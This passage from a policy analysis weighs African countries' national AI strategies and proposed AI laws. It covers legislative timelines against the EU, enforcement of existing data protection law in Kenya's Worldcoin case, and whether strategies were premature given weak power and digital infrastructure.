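The timing of the plans also weakens the criticism. The EU proposed an AI law three years after its 2018 strategy and adopted it three years later. At that pace, Rwanda would adopt a law in 2029, Ethiopia in 2030 and Kenya in 2031. Ethiopia and Kenya had draft laws within about a year of their plans, faster than the EU. Only Mauritius has clearly had as long as the EU did, and it has no general AI law, so it is the one case so far that supports Yilma and Wodajo's argument.

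They warn that African policymakers will be "settling for less" than other regions if they do not follow their strategies with robust governance. Whether that is true depends on how much a separate AI law would add.

### Can existing laws do the job?

The OECD thinks governments often shouldn't start with a new AI act. Regulators could instead apply the laws they already enforce to AI while they learn more about the technology. For example, a health regulator would check diagnostic software, and a central bank would check automated lending. Governments could also test products in sandboxes before writing permanent rules.

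AI governance in Kenya rests mainly on the Data Protection Act and sector rules, according to the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026).

The main difficulty is enforcement. About 35 African countries have data protection laws, according to Onunwa and Shehu, but Danish Rayola, a lawyer they consulted, says that many regulators lack the power or resources to audit algorithms. The Republic of Congo passed its data protection law in 2019 and still had no working regulator to apply it six years later.

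Worldcoin, a project that collects biometric data to give people a digital identity, committed several breaches of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act, according to research by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska that Yilma and Wodajo summarise. Kenya therefore didn't need an AI act to establish that the company had done wrong. But the researchers found problems with enforcement, especially in controlling how the data was processed and making sure the company deleted it.

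A new AI act would face the same problem. Kenya's bill would have needed auditors who understand AI, and so would stricter enforcement of the present law. The government could hire them without waiting for parliament.

Existing laws still have gaps. Data protection rules do little about a deepfake of a politician or an unsafe system that uses no personal data, and they are hard to apply to foreign companies with no local office. The OECD suggests taxing those companies' local revenue or setting conditions for market access, though it says both are only partial solutions. A short law on specific harms would probably suit most African countries better than a copy of the EU's act, whose high-risk rules have already been delayed by a lack of technical standards.

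### Did the strategies come too early?

Many African governments have built AI strategies on earlier digital plans that they never carried out, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. Soon after Kenya launched its AI strategy, the Center argued that governments may be focusing on AI prematurely. Countries can do little with a strategy if they lack the power, connectivity and good data that AI systems need. A focus on AI may also distract from simpler digital tools that already work. If the world's attention then moves to another technology, governments could be left with plans that nobody wants to fund.

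Zambia is the organisation's clearest example. Its strategy runs from 2024 to 2026 and sets goals for the first 100 days, first year and second year. Providing reliable electricity and rural internet access would take far longer. The government launched the plan in November 2024, when drought had cut hydroelectric output and many Zambians had no power for most of the day.

*World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the Bank has similarly advised the country to use and adapt existing AI before pursuing more ambitious goals, because its digital infrastructure is weak and skills are short. A month earlier, technology executives from Ghana, Egypt and Zimbabwe had praised Ethiopia's first AI university, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). The university is compatible with the Bank's advice if it mostly trains people to adapt existing systems.

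The usual argument for a national plan is that it helps a country pay for what it lacks. The Global Center on AI Governance partly agrees, saying that a separate AI strategy signals commitment, sets priorities for spending and gives investors more certainty about the rules. Half of the estimated cost of Kenya's strategy is for digital infrastructure, which supports the argument, though only as planned spending.

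The record on spending is mixed. Ethiopia's AI budget rose by 42% in birr in the year after its policy, but it did not rise in dollars. Nigeria raised $3.5 million while officials were drafting a strategy. These sums are small, and none of the money was for power lines or rural broadband. Kenya's largest foreign pledge came before its strategy, and South Africa funds AI research without an adopted policy.

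Basic infrastructure has usually been funded separately from AI plans. The World Bank is financing a $72.4 million digital project in Gabon that includes a national data centre, and it lent Burkina Faso $150 million for digital transformation. Neither country had an AI strategy in October 2025. So countries can get this kind of funding without an AI plan, and there is little sign that having one helps.

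Governments can also undercut their own plans. Kenya's strategy prioritizes digital infrastructure, but its Finance Act 2026 increased the cost of software and cloud services by 25%, according to a July headline on the news site Techweez. For a start-up that rents computing power abroad, that increase probably matters more than anything in the strategy so far.

The critics are right about the order of spending, but that is a weak reason to delay a strategy. Drafting one costs little compared with building a power station, and rules on data or procurement can be useful before a country has much computing power. The greater risk is that a few capable officials spend years on AI documents while the digital projects that AI depends on fall behind.

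The Democratic Republic of the Congo's government is trying to avoid that choice by including its planned 2026–2030 AI strategy in a wider $1.5 billion digital plan. This puts AI and the networks it needs under one ministry. But the government had not disclosed how much of the money was for AI, so outsiders could not tell whether the AI strategy had any funding.
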